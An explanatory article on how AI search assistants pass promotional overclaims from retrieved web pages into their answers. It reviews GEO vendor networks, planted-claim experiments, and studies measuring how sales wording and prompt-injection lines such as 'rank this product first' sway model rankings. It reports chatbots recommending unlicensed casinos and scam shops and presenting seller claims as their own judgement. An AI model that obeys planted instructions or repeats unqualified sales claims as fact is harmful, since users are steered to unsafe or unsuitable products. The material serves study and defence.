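# How AI assistants should handle promotional overclaims in the web pages they retrieve

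## How sales claims get from a web page into an assistant's answer

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries at the top of Google's search results) answer many questions by searching the web. The assistant fetches pages, and a language model uses text from them to write an answer with links to some of the sources. This text is called retrieved content, to distinguish it from what the model learned in training. Much of it comes from sellers, and the answer can state as fact a seller's claim that a product is fair, safe or legal.

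In February 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain reported that Google's AI Overviews, when asked for reviews of a brand of cannabis gummies, repeated the company's own claim that the product was safe and had no side effects. That May, in On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, Germain described a supplement company that dismissed "very serious health concerns" and got the AI to call its product "completely safe". In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, whose title refers to a joke article Germain planted in the same way, the reporter also mentioned reviews of a medical product that came from a company's fake study, and financial advice that came from sponsored content. None of this required breaking into Google's systems, because the assistant took the claims from web pages it found.

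### Puffery, unqualified claims and overclaims

A single line of sales copy often mixes factual claims with praise too vague to be true or false. *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a Chinese network that publishes promotional articles for paying clients. One article presents a skin product as the country's No. 1 spot fader and, in the paper's translation of its title, "the only state-certified spot remover, publicly acclaimed". "Publicly acclaimed" is puffery, or vague praise that can't be checked. "The only state-certified spot remover" is a factual claim, since the certifying body either has or has not certified a rival. "No. 1" could be either until somebody specifies what the ranking measures.

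An unqualified claim leaves out the conditions, exceptions, place or date that its truth depends on. For example, "These gummies are legal" may be true in one state and false in the next. An overclaim is a factual claim stated more strongly than the evidence allows. "Completely safe" is an overclaim for almost any supplement, because it means that no buyer will have any side effects, which no study could establish. Leaving out a condition is one way to overclaim, although an unqualified claim may still be true for the person who asked.

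Small changes of wording can move a sentence from one of these categories to another. For example, nothing could refute the invented claim "These gummies are wonderfully gentle", but a single documented side effect would refute "These gummies cause no side effects". Adding "in 40 adults who took one a day for a month" narrows the claim and gives a sceptic a trial to ask for. An assistant summarising the page could accidentally make the first of these changes by shortening "gentle" to "safe".

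### From the question to the answer

Users can't see most of this process. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, observed part of it by sending 651 questions about US home internet service to the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini through their developer interfaces. ChatGPT's developer interface returns the searches and the ranked list of pages as well as the answer. The study used small models, and the consumer apps may behave differently.

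The assistant begins by rewriting the question. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically turns the user's query into one or more targeted queries when it uses an outside search provider. Google's version, which it calls "query fan-out", runs several related searches across subtopics and data sources. In tests by Chen and Koudas, ChatGPT's model wrote about four keyword-style queries per question and kept 43% of the question's words. It added the current year to 23% of the queries and a brand the user had not named to 28%. Rewriting may remove important words. For example, "Are these gummies safe with my blood pressure tablets?" could become the product's name plus "reviews 2026", which omits blood pressure.

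The user's phrasing also affects the answer. HouseFresh's *Beware of the Google AI salesman and its cronies*, a 2025 investigation by a product-review site that competes with Google's answers for readers, found that AI Overviews about air purifiers were full of sales language even when the question was about a purifier's drawbacks. Asking for "a good reason not to buy" the same kind of product brought up critical reviews, along with some drawbacks the AI had invented.

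The next step is ranking. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT's order of pages followed similarity of meaning to the rewritten queries more than it followed shared words, though neither explained much of the order. Similarity of meaning doesn't measure accuracy. A regulator's warning about a whole class of ingredients may match "gummies reviews 2026" much worse than a paid review with those words in its title. The order matters because ChatGPT retrieved 26 pages per question on average and cited three. It cited 43.8% of the pages in first place and 3.5% of those in places 11 to 20, so a cautious page far down the list is unlikely to be cited.

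The assistant also can't count on ordinary search rankings to have weeded out weak pages. Of the pages that ChatGPT retrieved, 97% were missing from Google's top 50 results for the same queries. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), which compares Google's classic search with Gemini and AI Overviews, concludes that generative search benefits niche content providers at the expense of established ones. Some of those niche providers will be excellent, but the paper still recommends that AI search companies draw more on popular and reputable sources, as classic search does.

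The system then extracts passages from the page, which can leave out a disclosure or a qualifier even if nobody tried to hide it. Suganthan, a search-optimization practitioner who studied the search commands that ChatGPT writes, infers from a length setting in them that most searches return a limited excerpt of a page. If this outsider's inference is right, the model may never receive the line in the page footer about who paid for the article. Even a prominent disclosure is usually separate from the text it applies to. eWeek's news report *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* has one above its opening paragraph: "We may make money when you click on links to our partners." An excerpt from the middle of the article would not include it. An excerpt can also omit qualifiers. A guide might open with "Yes, these gummies are legal" and, two paragraphs later, list the states where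 they are illegal. Suganthan advises site owners to put the sentence that answers the question where an excerpt starts, but a seller who follows this sensible advice has no particular reason to put the exceptions there too.

Finally, the model writes the answer and attaches citations. At this step, the words that tell the reader whose claim it is are the easiest to lose. A short answer tends to reduce "the company describes the product as safe" to "the product is safe". The model may also treat two pages as separate sources when they are really one. Tang and colleagues traced a ranking of road-bike makers, "one king and four queens", that named a paying client of the network as king. An article by one of the network's accounts and an article on a separate car site shared a passage of 2,630 characters. Baidu's assistant Wenxin repeated the ranking in two of three runs and cited both pages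 in one of them, so a reader would have counted two sources for a single text. Google's AI Overviews handled the same claim better. It named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

Citations only partly solve this problem. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's search results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect. Chen and Koudas found that 46% of ChatGPT's mentions of brands that the question had not named had no support in any cited page, apparently because the brands came from the model's training data. Many users also never open a source, so they don't see a disclosure on the source page. Germain told On Point that something like 60% of Google searches now end without a click to another site.

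### Why the pages leave the conditions out

The publisher of an affiliate page earns money when readers click through, sign up or buy. If 10,000 people read a page, 3% of them buy and each sale pays $5, the page earns $1,500. If a paragraph on side effects puts off a third of the buyers, the page earns $1,000, minus the cost of writing the paragraph. Testing the product costs more still and brings in no extra money unless readers notice and come back. Consumer Reports' *Consumer Choice on the Internet* reports that publishers commonly recommend products without finding out whether they are any good, because they need affiliate revenue to replace falling advertising revenue. Consumer Reports' business is testing products, and it has lost traffic to such pages, so it has a stake in the complaint, but the arithmetic supports it. HouseFresh also found affiliate links in Reddit posts that asked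 for advice on the linked products.

For a sponsored guide, the seller pays a publication upfront for an article that looks editorial, and the publication keeps the fee whether or not anyone buys the product. The publication therefore has little reason to insist on caveats that the seller does not want. Snopes' *PureKana CBD Gummies Reviews on Google Are Fake* (2022) found that searches for reviews of one brand of gummies made with CBD, a compound from cannabis, led mostly to sponsored articles on otherwise legitimate news sites. Some of the articles misleadingly used the name of the television show *Shark Tank*. They were already in the search results two years before Google launched AI Overviews.

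Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing web content so that AI systems will cite it or recommend what it promotes. lilyraynyc's *Is Google Finally Cracking Down on Self-Promotional Listicles?* describes one of the most common tactics, in which a company's blog lists the best products in its field and puts the company's own first. According to Search Engine Land, many of these lists include competitors the company has not tested and scores that are subjective or made up.

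Other companies hire a vendor to publish promotional articles for them. Tang and colleagues ordered two articles about a fictitious company from one such vendor and traced the accounts that published them to a network of 1,985 accounts, with an estimated 466,357 promotional articles on three Chinese platforms. The median account on one of these platforms, Bilibili, had nine followers. A business with so few readers can't survive on income from clicks. Its clients pay to appear in the text that assistants retrieve, and articles that rank one brand first suit them best. Ranked and "which brand is best" articles grew from 16% of promotional pieces on the network's main Bilibili accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025. In 2026, 63% of such articles had a top-ten or similar ranking in the title, 51% had the year and 27% had a superlative. One article on liver pills, which an assistant cited, ends with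 advice to choose a brand with clear clinical data, with the client named as an example, and to "keep taking it".

It is less clear whether overclaiming itself helps a page get into an answer. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) reports that Aggarwal and colleagues, who introduced the term GEO, found that authoritative language, quotations and statistics can affect whether a source appears. But they measured what a model does with a fixed set of sources. Chen and Koudas compared real pages from the same website and found a robust effect only for pages whose titles and paragraphs matched the questions people ask. A careful page can match a question as well as one that overclaims, so this kind of ranking neither favours overclaims nor penalises them. Chen and Koudas also found that ChatGPT cited list pages about half as readily as other pages of equal rank,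 which suggests that vendors of ranked lists may be promising their clients too much.

Google tells site owners that making separate pages for every variation of a search, mainly to manipulate AI responses, breaks its spam policy. eWeek reports that the policy now explicitly covers attempts to manipulate generative AI answers. A single overclaim on a seller's ordinary product page does not obviously fall under either rule.

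### Paid placement and planted instructions

All the promotion described so far reaches the assistant through retrieved pages. The seller pays a publisher, a vendor or nobody, and the company that runs the assistant may not know about any payment. Placed advertising is promotion that that company shows to the model or the user. Futurism's *Unwelcome Addition* describes Google's example, a search for how to get grass stains out of jeans, where the AI summary comes with "Sponsored" ads for stain removers. Google sells that space, knows the buyer and labels the ad, none of which it can do for a sentence in an article that a gummies company paid a newspaper to run.

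Ads and manufacturers' claims repeated in an AI answer can be hard to tell apart on the screen. HouseFresh found sponsored product listings above AI Overviews that recommended air purifiers, and traced 43.1% of the facts in those Overviews to the manufacturer, through its own website or through product details it had supplied to retailers. Only the listings were labeled "Sponsored". This section is about the manufacturer's facts, which appeared below them without a label.

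A web page can also contain text addressed to the model, such as a hidden instruction to ignore other sources and recommend a certain brand. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The danger is that the model follows text it should only read, and the defence is to keep commands separate from reading material. An overclaim such as "completely safe" is different because it would mislead a human reader as well as the model, while the hidden instruction would mean nothing to a human. A filter that detects commands would let the gummies claim through because it contains none.

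## How often assistants pass sales claims on

Estimates vary widely because testers asked different questions and counted different things as failures. When journalists asked chatbots for online casinos, three quarters of the replies recommended unlicensed ones. When a brand-protection company asked where to buy 151 brands, 9% of the answers mentioned a risky shop, sometimes with a warning. Neither figure measures how often an assistant repeats a sales claim it has read. To measure that, a tester would also have to count the claims the assistant read and left out, but consumer apps display only some of the pages they retrieve.

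### Unlicensed casinos

Peigné and Portocarrero (2026), in *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites*, reported a two-week test by Investigate Europe, a cross-border journalism organisation. Reporters in ten European countries gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok, Claude and Mistral's Le Chat a range of prompts in their national languages. Three quarters of the replies recommended gambling sites not licensed in Europe.

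The chatbots described some of these sites as "secure and fast" or "perfect for competitive players". "Perfect" is puffery, but "secure" is a factual claim, and the missing licence counts against it because casinos without a national licence don't offer the same consumer protections as legal ones, and players may run into scams. In Austria, Gemini overclaimed by saying that customers had used casinos without local licences "for years without any problems".

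The three-quarters figure combines two different kinds of request. Some prompts explicitly asked for casinos outside the rules, such as ones without identity checks or ones that national self-exclusion schemes don't cover. These schemes let people block their own access to every legal gambling site in the country. An assistant that names unlicensed casinos in reply has failed to protect a possibly vulnerable user, but it has also given the user what they asked for, so the failure is little evidence of whether sales copy misled the assistant.

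Other prompts asked only for casinos with the "best bonuses and fast payouts". These prompts did not request unlicensed sites, so the assistants introduced any that appeared in the answers. In Greece, ChatGPT responded with ten casinos that had "remarkable features", all of them on the Greek regulator's blacklist. Copilot recommended unlicensed casinos in Austria. Peigné and Portocarrero give no separate rate for these prompts, so the investigation does not show how often they led to unlicensed casinos. AlienWP's *AI chatbots recommending unlicensed online casinos*, a secondary report, lists counts for individual chatbots (27 of 30 prompts for Meta AI, 26 for Gemini and 22 for ChatGPT), but these also combine the two kinds of request.

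Claude was the chatbot most likely to avoid naming unlicensed operators. Others named them and added a warning. In France, Copilot listed ten casinos that don't check identity, but declined to "encourage their use" and cited the risk of fraud. ChatGPT listed offshore sites for British users and told them to do their own safety checks before joining any. Such warnings are better than nothing, but these answers still gave users the operators' names.

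OpenAI said that ChatGPT is trained to refuse requests that facilitate illicit behaviour, and that it had done so here while offering factual information and lawful alternatives. That account seems inconsistent with the ten blacklisted casinos in Greece. Microsoft said that Copilot draws on various websites, encourages users to review the sources and has several layers of protection, including human review. Meta, X, Mistral, Anthropic and Google did not respond to the reporters.

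### Fake and risky shops

Podqi sells brands protection against counterfeits, so it benefits when shoppers and brands worry about fake shops. In September 2026 it asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy each of 151 brands, whether the brand shipped abroad and what its regional websites were. The brands included Lululemon, Birkenstock and much smaller names. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language news report, gives the total as 6,795 answers over two rounds, an average of 15 per brand from each assistant. Podqi counted a site as risky if it impersonated a brand, appeared to sell counterfeits or sat on an abandoned domain that a scammer could take over.

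Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of these risky answers, 57% recommended the site as a place to shop, 34% showed it without comment and 9% warned the shopper away, according to Landymore (2026) in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, which draws on a report in The Verge. So about 5% of all the answers recommended a risky shop.

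ChatGPT warned users in 24% of its risky answers. It produced roughly three in ten of all risky answers, so it must account for most of the 9% that carried a warning, and Perplexity and Gemini must have warned users very rarely. Gemini did best because it showed fewer bad sites, not because it flagged them.

The rate also depended on the question and the date. Questions about international delivery and regional websites brought up risky sites in 16% of answers, and the problem was about half as common for well-known brands as for smaller ones. The overall rate fell from 12% to 7% between the two rounds, both in September. Podqi wrote the questions in advance, and Antipov points out that the results don't show how many people followed the links or lost money. Google and OpenAI said they were still improving accuracy and protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity cited its strong results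 in independent tests and conceded that no system is perfectly accurate.

Podqi counted web addresses rather than claims, and an assistant may list a shop without repeating anything the shop says about itself. But in one answer, Perplexity called an unrelated site the official store of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic.

### Ordinary product questions

Investigate Europe and Podqi both chose subjects in which bad sites are common. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) instead used questions that people had typed into chatbots. The researchers took 117 short questions about physical products from two public collections of conversations and submitted each one three times to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search, through Dutch internet connections in September 2026. Their audit is useful because it records which sources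 the assistants displayed and how firmly they worded their answers, though it did not check whether the answers were true.

Editorial and review sites made up 56.7% of the domains that ChatGPT displayed and 45.2% of Gemini's. AI Overviews drew on a wider mix, with 25.4% editorial or review sites; 22.2% forums, social media and other user-written sites; 17.8% retailers and marketplaces; and 16.1% manufacturers and brands. About a third of its domains therefore belonged to companies with something to sell. The true share of sources with a sales interest could be much higher, because the categories describe the type of site and not how it makes money, and a review site may rely on affiliate links. A language model sorted the domains and the researchers checked only a sample, so they treat these shares as exploratory.

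The assistants rarely relied on the same sources. For the same question, ChatGPT and Gemini shared 5.4% of their displayed domains on average, and in more than three quarters of the comparisons they shared none. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* reports that Google's AI Overviews and its ordinary results shared 18% of their sources across all queries, but only 8% for shopping keywords. A seller's page missing from one assistant's answer may well appear in another's.

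Repeating a question to the same assistant also changed the answer. Only 17.8% of the products that ChatGPT named in either of two runs appeared in both. The figure was 28.7% for Gemini and 42.1% for AI Overviews. The real overlap is somewhat higher, because the count treated "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. A single answer, good or bad, therefore shows only what an assistant can say, and the next person to ask may get a different one.

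ChatGPT stated a preference in the first person, such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers that recommended a product. Gemini did so in 7% and AI Overviews in 2%. ChatGPT also called some product the best in 73% of these answers, compared with 43% for Gemini and 48% for AI Overviews. If the reason for a choice came from a manufacturer's page, first-person wording presents it as the assistant's own judgement instead of attributing it to the manufacturer.

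The researchers also sent every question to the developer interfaces. ChatGPT's developer interface shared only 12% of its domains with the consumer version and displayed manufacturers' sites more often, which is another reason to doubt that Chen and Koudas's developer-interface measurements hold for the consumer app. The researchers recovered an AI Overview in only 134 of 351 searches, and *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* reports an even lower rate, 17.4%, for shopping keywords on Google. Any error rate for AI Overviews therefore applies only to searches that produce an overview.

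### Claims that testers planted

Some testers put a false claim on the web to see whether assistants would repeat it. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, the reporter Germain describes spending 20 minutes in early 2026 writing an article called "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs" for a personal website. The article ranked Germain first, citing a championship that does not exist. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, the Gemini app and AI Overviews were repeating the ranking, but Claude was not.

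The chatbots sometimes noted that the article might be a joke. After Germain added the words "this is not satire", they seemed to take it more seriously for a while. If so, the page's own assurance was enough to remove a sensible doubt. But Germain asked the questions informally, with help from other people, and published no counts. Nobody else had any reason to publish an answer to the question, either. Google said its ranking systems keep search results "99% spam-free", and both Google and OpenAI said they tell users their tools can make mistakes.

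A claim about a real product can spread the same way. *How Companies Hijack AI Chatbots* (Phan Nay, 2026) describes a consultant who paid about $80 for a press release that called their new book on search optimization "bestselling". Hundreds of sites carried the release, including the Associated Press and Yahoo. When another consultant searched for bestselling books on the subject, AI Overviews recommended the book and cited the copies as evidence. To a reader, respected news organisations would have seemed to support the claim, though its only source was the book's author.

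Some tests used invented products or companies. Chinese state television made up a wristband called "Apollo 9", and chatbots recommended it. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reports that some users still got the recommendation a day after the broadcast exposed the product as fake, although most chatbots were giving corrected answers by then. The marketing agency Fractl invented a company, and ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026) reports that AI models recommended it in up to 100% of test runs, which is the worst result rather than the average.

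*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful of these experiments, which tested ten AI search tools from China and the US. In April 2026 the researchers posted an article on each of three topics to each of nine public platforms, such as Medium, YouTube and the Chinese portal Sohu, making 27 articles in all. The first topic was an invented engineering concept, the "Cactus Gravity Protocol". The second was an invented split keyboard that supposedly reduced wrist pressure by 62.3%. The third was a real debate, whether AI will replace junior programmers, to which they added an invented statistic. Each article contained distinctive names and numbers, so the researchers could recognise its content in an answer even without a citation.

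Eight of the ten tools cited the invented concept within seven days. They cited the other topics much less, as the table shows. Its percentages cover only a tool's answers from the day it first cited an article on the topic. Across all tools and the whole week, 17.5% of answers cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated a planted detail.

| Topic | Tools that cited it within a week | Answers that cited it | Answers that repeated a planted detail |
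|---|---|---|---|
| Invented engineering concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Debate about junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The keyboard is the closest of the three to an ordinary sales claim, and the result is fairly reassuring. Only the Chinese tools Doubao, Qwen and Wenxin cited it during the week, and even they seldom repeated its invented test results. ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok and Perplexity did not cite it. The questions about the keyboard asked for comparisons and purchase advice, which may have brought in pages about real keyboards, but Liu and colleagues did not separate this explanation from others.

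A follow-up gave less reassuring results. It tested ten more invented topics, including a smart door latch, a toy and a snack shop, with only three posts for each. Nine of the ten topics got into at least one tool's answers. Across 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a planted post and 28.8% repeated a planted detail, so a tool that cited one of these posts usually passed on its claims. The tenth topic, a scented storage box, never appeared in 210 answers. The researchers think the tools misread its name or rewrote it into something else, which would make its absence an accident rather than a sign of caution. DeepSeek, a Chinese assistant, cited none of the planted pages in either experiment.

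Where an article was published also mattered. In a separate test with real but obscure travel destinations, the tools cited none of 40 articles on a self-hosted WordPress site within a week, while a single article on a platform they already cited often was enough to get into an answer. Germain's personal website did far better than the WordPress site, perhaps because the hot-dog article had no competition, or because a BBC reporter's site was already better known.

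The researchers paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote an invented research method. The vendor published 13 posts within 28 minutes, and within another hour Doubao had cited one of them and repeated its invented terms. This was a single purchase, so it shows that a vendor can succeed but not how often vendors do. In the main experiment, the researchers deleted the 27 articles after 11 days. Citations fell, but four days later Doubao was still citing the deleted pages on the invented concept.

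Liu and colleagues rightly left out health, finance and public safety for ethical reasons, so the most careful experiment did not directly test claims that a product is safe. The evidence on those claims is mostly individual cases that journalists found, such as the cannabis gummies. These results can't show whether a tool is more careful about a supplement than about a toy.

### Did the sales pages cause the answers?

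Before planting articles that contained invented details, Liu and colleagues checked that neither the AI tools nor ordinary web searches returned those details. When the details later appeared in an answer, they must have come from the planted articles. Such experiments show that a sales page can put a claim into an answer, but they don't measure what share of the bad answers in daily use comes about this way.

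In the casino investigation, the link to promotional pages rests on a remark by Paulo Dimas, who heads the Center for Responsible AI in Portugal. He told Peigné and Portocarrero that illegal operators flood the internet with promotional pages and that models learn their marketing language from them. This is plausible, and the chatbots' enthusiasm sounds like casino advertising, but nobody measured the effect, and the journalists did not trace the answers to particular pages. Dimas was also talking about training data. If the wording came from there, better filtering of retrieved pages would not remove it. Some of the prompts had asked for unlicensed casinos anyway.

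The shopping results have several possible causes too. Antipov reports that the assistants sometimes made up regional stores for brands that had none, so those errors did not come from a sales page. In June 2026 the scam-checking service Ask Silver found that ChatGPT was listing copies of the website of Russell & Bromley, a shoe retailer that had stopped trading independently. According to Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores*, researchers suspect "AI poisoning", meaning that scammers planted pages to influence the models. They have not shown this, and a convincing copy of a well-known shop might get into search results without targeting AI.

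Citations are weaker evidence of what shaped an assistant's answer than they look. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues decline to infer from the displayed sources which pages shaped a recommendation. Findings by Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* support this caution. The researchers, who work for a Beijing technology company, put 614 queries to four Chinese assistants. Only 8.3% of the brands in the cited pages appeared in the answers, and about 13% of the brand mentions in the answers matched no page cited at the time. Chen and Koudas found a much higher share of unmatched mentions for ChatGPT, but they counted only brands that the question had not named.

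It is also unclear whether strong wording made any difference. To test this, someone would have to give an assistant the same page twice, once with "completely safe" and once with a properly qualified claim, and compare the answers. Liu and colleagues wrote all their articles to a single template, with at least three signs of authority such as statistics or attributed quotations. They published no plainer version for comparison, so their articles might have done just as well without the statistics.

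## What makes a model accept a sales claim

Three experiments from 2026, on shopping questions, skincare and prescription drugs, changed only the promotional text. In each, a few lines of promotion often changed what a model recommended. Text that looked like evidence, or like a direct answer to the question, had the largest effects, while most models gave little weight to warnings that stock was running out. All three experiments gave the model the promotional text directly, so they don't show how often an assistant would retrieve such text.

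### One rewritten page among 22

For *SafeGEO* (2026), Wen, Liu and colleagues wrote 600 shopping questions about six kinds of product: AI meeting transcribers, baby monitors, carry-on backpacks, air purifiers, noise-cancelling headphones and office chairs. Each question contains requirements that a product either meets or fails. In one question, the transcriber must have a particular security certification, a promise that the vendor won't train AI on customers' audio, and single sign-on (SSO, which lets employees log in with their company account) on the cheapest paid plan.

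The researchers used ChatGPT's shopping feature to find about 20 candidate products per question, along with web pages about them. They then replaced the product names with invented ones so a model could not rely on what it had learned about a brand in training. The model received the question, the list of products and 22 documents, and had to rank the products and cite its evidence.

For each question, the researchers picked three incorrect products at random. Of these, 97.4% failed at least one requirement. GPT-5.5 then wrote a ten-line seller's page for each product, and only this page changed between tests. For example, the invented tool CanopyMeet Pilot meets two of the three requirements but doesn't offer SSO on the cheapest plan. In the most elaborate promotional version, its page is titled "2026 Buyer Guide", reports that a buyer checklist marks the SSO requirement as satisfied, mentions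 awards, and instructs AI assistants to rank the tool first. Another of the 22 documents still gives the correct SSO information.

A product might rise in the ranking simply because it has a tidy new page. To control for this, the researchers used a truthful-rewrite control, a seller's page with the same ten-line layout and position among the documents as a promotional page, and nearly the same length. It makes only supported claims and states the product's limitation. Any large difference between the results for the two pages must therefore come from the wording. The truthful page had little effect. Gemma, one of the models tested, put the flawed product in its top three 3.4% of the time with the truthful page and 3.2% with the original source.

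Promotional wording made the models much more likely to place flawed products in their top three. Eight of the 22 promotional versions imitate pages that a real seller might publish, such as a buyer's guide or an FAQ. With these eight, flawed products reached the top three in an average of 79.6% of answers from Google's Gemma 4 31B, 78.3% from Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, 90.9% from Mistral's Devstral Small 2 24B and 72.6% from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With the truthful page, the rates ranged from 3.4% to 12.7%. The largest single rise, 83.2 percentage points, occurred when Devstral was given a page that combined every technique the researchers had identified.

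Gemma's first choice failed one of the shopper's requirements 75.6% of the time, up from 16.9%. Its top three still included one of the best products 67.9% of the time, down slightly from 71.2%. Shoppers who bought the first choice would usually get something unsuitable, though they could often find a good product by comparing all three.

GPT-5.5 labelled which requirements each product met, and its errors make the exact rates uncertain. Two people checked 60 of the cases and agreed with its labels 79% and 75% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (77%). The same labels applied to the truthful and promotional pages, so labelling errors can't explain a jump from 3% to 80%. A more important limit is that none of the four models powers a leading consumer assistant. Gemma, Qwen and Devstral are fairly small models that anyone can download.

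The promotional page's position and the number of documents also mattered. With DeepSeek, the flawed product reached the top three 75.9% of the time when the promotional page was at the front of the documents and 58.4% of the time when it was at the end. When the researchers cut the set to five documents, the rate rose to 99.3%. An assistant that reads only a few pages may therefore be especially vulnerable to promotional claims.

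### False claims, missing caveats and disguised sellers

Wen and colleagues split this kind of sales writing into seven techniques and tested each one alone and in combination. The table gives the percentage of answers in which a flawed product reached the top three.

| Technique | What the seller changes | Gemma | Qwen | Devstral | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (truthful page) | Nothing; the page states the limitation | 3.4 | 8.1 | 12.7 | 4.6 |
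| Unsupported claim | Claims that the product meets a requirement it fails | 44.8 | 66.0 | 74.0 | 56.8 |
| Omitted caveat | Leaves out the limitation | 68.9 | 55.3 | 80.4 | 67.8 |
| Irrelevant praise | Adds awards or popularity that have little to do with the question | 42.2 | 28.8 | 71.4 | 42.9 |
| Disguised seller | Styles the page as an independent guide | 47.3 | 49.1 | 83.1 | 54.4 |
| Padded evidence | Adds vague benchmarks, ratings or expert phrases | 52.2 | 49.2 | 78.2 | 66.7 |
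| Prominence | Adds quick answers, headings and repeated search terms | 62.5 | 72.8 | 85.6 | 70.9 |
| Instruction to the model | Tells AI assistants to rank or cite the product first | 19.2 | 21.7 | 83.2 | 42.4 |

Omitting a caveat worked better than making the false claim with Gemma, Devstral and DeepSeek, even though it doesn't require the seller to write anything false. Only Qwen responded more to the false claim. Omissions may work better because they don't conflict with the correct information elsewhere in the documents, as a false claim does. If the same holds for legal claims, a gummies company could gain as much by leaving out the states that ban its product as by claiming that it is legal everywhere. An assistant could mislead the user even if it copied such a page accurately.

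Styling the seller's page as an independent guide, with a new title and a few lines of framing, raised the rate at which flawed products reached the top three from 3.4% to 47.3% with Gemma and from 12.7% to 83.1% with Devstral. The page still stated the product's limitation, because the study's rules allowed only the unsupported claim and the omitted caveat to alter that line. Praise, padding and prominence also worked with the limitation still on the page. An exception in the small print may therefore do little to protect a user if the rest of the page promotes the product.

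Prominence was the most effective single technique with Qwen, Devstral and DeepSeek, and the second most effective with Gemma. The technique involves more than the layout its name suggests. In the wording Wen and colleagues published, the CanopyMeet page uses a question and answer to call the tool a top choice for this request and a direct fit for the user's needs. This is close to puffery because it doesn't mention SSO or any other requirement.

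The models seem to have taken this vague praise as proof that a product met a specific requirement. One shopper wanted headphones with at least 30 hours of battery life. Gemma rejected one pair because its battery fell short when it read the truthful page, but ranked the same pair first when it read the version styled as an independent guide. It described the pair as "a leading match and direct fit for the user's needs" and didn't mention the battery. Wen and colleagues chose six such failures to publish in detail, and in four of them Gemma justified its first choice by calling it a leading match. These examples show how the failure happens but not how common it is.

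The exact wording could matter more than the technique. Two of the 22 versions combine prominence with an instruction to the model. Flawed products entered 20.6% of Gemma's top threes with the bare version, which the researchers wrote to isolate the two techniques, and 76.3% with the version that imitates a real seller's page. Qwen's rate rose from 28.9% to 81.3%. Wen and colleagues conclude that a coherent page works better than a collection of techniques. Their other results with Gemma support this, since the bare version of all seven techniques together reached only 29.8%, well below the omitted caveat alone. But DeepSeek's rates for the two versions that combine prominence with an instruction were almost identical (52.0% and 51.3%), so coherence does not explain every model's behaviour.

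### Claims that sound like evidence

Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, tested promotional language on products with no real differences. They presented themselves as a 25-year-old programmer with oily skin and asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to choose between two skincare products, one from a well-known brand such as CeraVe and one from a brand they had invented. The products had the same ingredients, price, star rating and number of reviews. When both descriptions were neutral, the models picked the invented brand about 4% of the time.

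Chu and Hou then added a sentence or two of sales language to the invented brand's description. The table shows how often the models picked the brand.

| Type of sales language | Example | Claude | GPT | Gemini | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A peer-reviewed trial with 120 participants | 55% | 69% | 99% | 73.3% |
| Social proof | 92% of users improved in four weeks | 7% | 69% | 81% | 50.7% |
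| Price comparison | A formula usually found at two to three times the price | 0% | 34% | 3% | 12.9% |
| Scarcity | Batches of 500 that sell out within days | 0% | 32% | 1% | 11.6% |
| Fear of loss | Skin damage that becomes visible within months | 0% | 25% | 2% | 9.6% |

All three models responded strongly to the invented trial. The full sentence was "Efficacy validated in peer-reviewed clinical trial (n=120, p<0.01)", and it followed a line about dermatologists who had helped develop the product. Like a scientific result, it gives a sample size and a measure of statistical significance, but it doesn't name a journal or an author or specify what the trial measured, so nobody could look it up. Claude mostly disregarded the claim about satisfied users, while GPT and Gemini accepted it most of the time. Only GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the three models, responded much to ordinary sales pressure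 such as limited batches.

Stronger authority claims had opposite effects on different models. The mildest version mentioned only "dermatologist input", and each model picked the invented brand less than 16% of the time. The most aggressive version claimed a partnership with a Stanford laboratory, a journal publication, a global award and a 97% recommendation rate among dermatologists. With this version, GPT's rate rose from 68.8% to 92.5% and Gemini's from 99.3% to 100%, while Claude's fell from 55.0% to 8.8%. When Chu and Hou combined the invented trial with praise from users, GPT's rate also rose, to 91.2%, and Claude's fell to 21.2%.

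Chu and Hou suggest that the combined claims looked "too good to be true" to Claude. That may be right, but the three versions of the authority claim differ in content as well as strength. The aggressive one says that dermatologists recommended the product in a "double-blind" evaluation, an odd description of a recommendation, and Claude may have reacted to that detail or to the named university. The estimate for Claude with the moderate claim is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 85%, and Chu and Hou call the pattern across the three strengths exploratory. It is therefore too early to say that overclaiming generally backfires with Claude. Either way, a seller who wanted to influence all three models would do well with the moderate version.

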